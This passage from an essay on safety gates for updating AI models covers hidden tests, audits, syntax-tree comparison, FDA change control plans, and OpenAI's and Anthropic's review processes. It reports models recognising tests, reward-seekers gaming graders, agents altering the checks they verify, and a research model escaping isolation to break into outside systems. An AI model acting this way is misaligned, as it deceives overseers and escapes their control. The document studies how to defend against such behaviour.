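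Proof-carrying code avoids the problem of the wrong program because the gate, and not the proposer, decides what the proof has to be about.

### Hidden checks, separate audits and comparing structure

The simplest response is to keep the gate's checks out of training. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, supports this with experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test of fictional ethical dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. A gate that relied on the test alone would have recorded a safety improvement that did not appear in the audits.

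Other training did carry over to situations unlike the training data. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although advising somebody is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. So a higher score after safety training can reflect a real improvement, and the training data helps show whether it does. An operator could require the certificate for a retrained model to record how closely its training data resembled the gate's tests.

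Hiding the checks works best against an agent that has fitted itself to particular test cases. It helps less against a reward-seeking agent, which may work out what an unfamiliar grader scores highly, and does not help against a model that recognises tests by their general style. Accept-or-reject decisions also reveal information about the hidden cases, as with any reused test set.

Separate audits can expose a candidate that is fitted to the gate's test, but once the operator rejects candidates because of an audit, selection also favours candidates that the audit wrongly passes. The operator therefore has to use some audits rarely. An audit also has to differ from the gate's test in more than its questions, because a model that recognises both as tests may behave equally well in both.

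An audit that changes what the candidate believes would be harder to pass in this way. The shop could run the same chats with and without signs of a test and compare the results, or apply Højmark and colleagues' method and reject any candidate with a larger grader gap than the incumbent. The method takes a lot of compute, since each comparison requires training two copies of the candidate on about 20 million tokens each. The false beliefs don't always take hold, and in some of the test environments the models seldom recalled them. Still, the method can distinguish between two candidates that behave equally well whenever good behaviour is rewarded, which ordinary tests can't do.

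Comparing the structure of programs is the most reliable of these defences where it applies, because the check is mechanical and involves no judgement that an agent could influence. To stop agents from changing the program they are meant to verify, SEVerA converts the original and annotated versions into syntax trees, which represent a program's structure, and requires the trees to match apart from the annotations. This comparison detects a changed starting value but ignores extra spaces.

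The comparison works there because the agent may make only one narrow kind of change. A self-improving agent is supposed to change its program, so a gate can compare only the parts that must stay the same. For the refund agent, these would include the identity check, the refund tool and the code that records what the agent did. If the gate didn't compare the identity check, a candidate could keep "verify, then refund" in its workflow but alter the check so that everybody passes. The comparison would also reject harmless rewrites of the protected parts, but this matters little if those parts seldom need to change. Updates to a model's weights have no equivalent comparison, because nobody can identify which weights must stay the same for the model to remain honest.

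## Gates on updates in use: medical software and AI developers

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States need a regulator's permission to sell a product and sometimes to change it. The leading AI developers mostly write and apply their own tests for new models. Both groups already gate their updates, and people make the main decisions in each.

### Medical software: approving a plan for changes

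If a device maker had to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new permission to sell its product every time it retrained a diagnostic model, it would probably update the model rarely. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker can carry out changes that the FDA has approved in advance, instead of seeking separate authorisation for each significant one, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

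The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), under which a plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its plan could contain:

- the planned changes: retraining the program to work with photographs from two new cameras;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them: which photographs to train on, which to hold back for testing, what share of ill patients the new version must detect, and how it reaches clinics;
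- an assessment of their impact: for example, that retraining might lower accuracy on photographs from older cameras, and how the tests would reveal this.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The guidance covers three application routes: 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. Afterwards, the company can install any update that the plan covers without another application, so in effect it operates a gate that the FDA has approved.

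Some changes still need a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which ones. If the company wanted its program to look for glaucoma as well, the company would have to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't mention that new medical use. The plan also doesn't cover an update that fails its tests, because the permission covers only changes made by the agreed method.

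Like a certified region of weights, a plan permits versions nobody has built yet. A certified region comes with a proof about every network inside it, but with a plan, FDA reviewers have to judge whether the proposed tests would catch a bad update. A company could control the error rate by setting a test level for each update and an error budget for the whole series, but a plan can have all three parts without either. A plan that compared each version only with the previous one would also be open to bio-creep.

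The guidance sets out a design for a gate but does not show that such gates work. Counting the devices with plans would show how widely companies use the procedure, but measuring its success would require knowing how many updates companies tried under their plans, how many failed the tests, and how the accepted ones performed in clinics.

### OpenAI: a review between stages

Frontier AI models now help build their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The current model therefore helps propose its own replacement, though people still decide what to train.

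OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The table follows a detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). "Alignment" here means the model itself tends to behave as its developer intends.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
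|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment with no internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff's real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | The tasks of outside people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI regards the move to internal use as a large change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products. Before that move, it tests for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays recorded work from its coding agent to measure more general tendencies. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and automated attacks, and outside organisations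 test the most capable models.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 policy on severe risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The tests are partly relative and partly absolute, with absolute thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at "Critical" it requires such safeguards during development too. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, but below High for AI self-improvement. Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model in September 2026, as the company announced in *Path to Astra*. It reached that threshold because, with the right tools, it can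 find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Reaching a threshold raises the standard that a model's safeguards must meet rather than leading to rejection, and people judge whether the safeguards meet it. Developers often compare a model's behaviour with that of the previous model. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. This comparison is useful, but it can't establish that either model is safe enough.

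OpenAI would like to base decisions about training on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. A safety case would serve as a certificate, but experts rather than a program would have to check it.

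#### What happens after a failure

The clearest evidence about OpenAI's gates comes from their failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It then built tests from these failures and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity.

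This was a false acceptance that rollback corrected. The incident supports giving a new model to a few staff first. The replays are weaker evidence because they tested the safeguards on kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about.

A more serious failure occurred in July 2026, when a research model escaped its isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run until smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, so doubt leads to a stop, as it does in a sound gate. The monitoring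 uses a lot of computation, roughly 20% of the amount it monitors.

On September 20, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert was one of the most serious kind, staff took about five times as long as the August rule allows. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The output also stops if that system breaks down.

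### Anthropic: an argument about overall risk

Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 has been in force since July 8, 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, version 3 puts less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. When a model is much more capable than earlier ones, the company has to explain what this changes in its last risk report, but the requirement does not trigger an automatic stop.

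Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such an assessment works. Its section on misalignment uses numbered claims, with likelihoods expressed in words. One claim is that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received, and tests of the models. Anthropic judges that each argument alone shows such misalignment to be only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

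Four moderate arguments make a stronger case together if they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each kind of evidence would look reassuring one time in four even if the model had this misalignment. All four would look reassuring together one time in 256 if they were independent, but as often as one time in four if a single cause could mislead them all. Anthropic lists one possible shared cause among the report's limitations, which is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude itself, which can hardly count as independent.

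Anthropic bases some of its decisions on comparison with an earlier model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated very low, and that it showed no new concerning alignment properties. This resembles an informal refinement argument with Fable 5 as the reference, but it relies on tests instead of a proof, and any mistake in assessing Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

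Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models has risen over the year. It called the overall risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. By September, it rated the risk from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as low instead of very low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic released both models despite the higher rating, but a gate that required each model to be no riskier than the last would have rejected them. The rise partly reflects new information, so it doesn't prove that the models themselves were worse.

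Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of these documents, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell which result would have triggered its next biological threshold. This objection is strong because a statistical gate's guarantee depends partly on fixing the limit before anyone sees the result. A limit chosen afterwards can always be set just above the result. Mowshowitz still agrees with the company's decision on that threshold and thinks most of its decisions are good, but he disputes its conclusion about AI that automates AI research.

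The policy also changes quickly. Versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect within ten weeks, and the August report lists updated thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of each revision, so outsiders can follow the changes. But because the policy is voluntary, Anthropic can revise the standard that its own new models must meet, and a protected layer is meant to prevent such revisions.

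### How these gates differ from proofs and statistical tests

| Gate | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement | Does anything control an error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical change plan | The permitted changes and their tests | Whether the tests are adequate | Only if the plan includes it |
| OpenAI's reviews | The stages, the capability thresholds and some rules for stopping | Whether the safeguards are sufficient | Not for the decision as a whole |
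| Anthropic's risk reports | The kinds of risk to assess | How likely each harm is, and whether a model has crossed a threshold | Not for the decision as a whole |
| Formal proof | The specification and axioms | Whether they capture safety and describe the system correctly | No error rate if the checker and axioms are sound |
| Statistical test | The harm measure, limit and test level | Whether the measure and the cases are suitable | Yes, under its assumptions |

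Developers could attach a statistical guarantee to the result of a single test, such as the share of harmful requests a model accepts, but not to the claim that the risk of catastrophe is low, because there is no sample of catastrophes from which to estimate it. These reviews therefore require judgement. Developers could still state beforehand which results would change their decision, as a medical change plan does for its tests.

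### What outsiders cannot observe

A record of released models can't show a gate's false acceptance rate. Suppose a developer releases ten models and two turn out to be unsafe. If its reviews also stopped eight unsafe candidates, the gate accepted two of the ten unsafe models it examined, or 20%. If the reviews stopped none, the gate accepted every unsafe model it examined. The public would see the same ten releases in both cases, and those releases could have other faults that nobody has found.

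Developers publish some of their failures. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and if staff disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, including a case in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. In another, the company exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which could teach a model to write reasoning that pleases a grader and so make it harder to monitor. These disclosures show that the controls sometimes fail, but not how often, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and the company chose to publish.

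Outside assessors see more than the public does, but developers set the conditions. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release using ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, writes that Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time with Mythos 5.1.

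OpenAI has begun to place assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive had promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The criticism matters because a rejected candidate or an overruled objection might appear only in internal messages.

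Even with complete access, there would be too few cases to estimate a small risk of catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk, 20 releases without a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about 14% per release, with 95% confidence.
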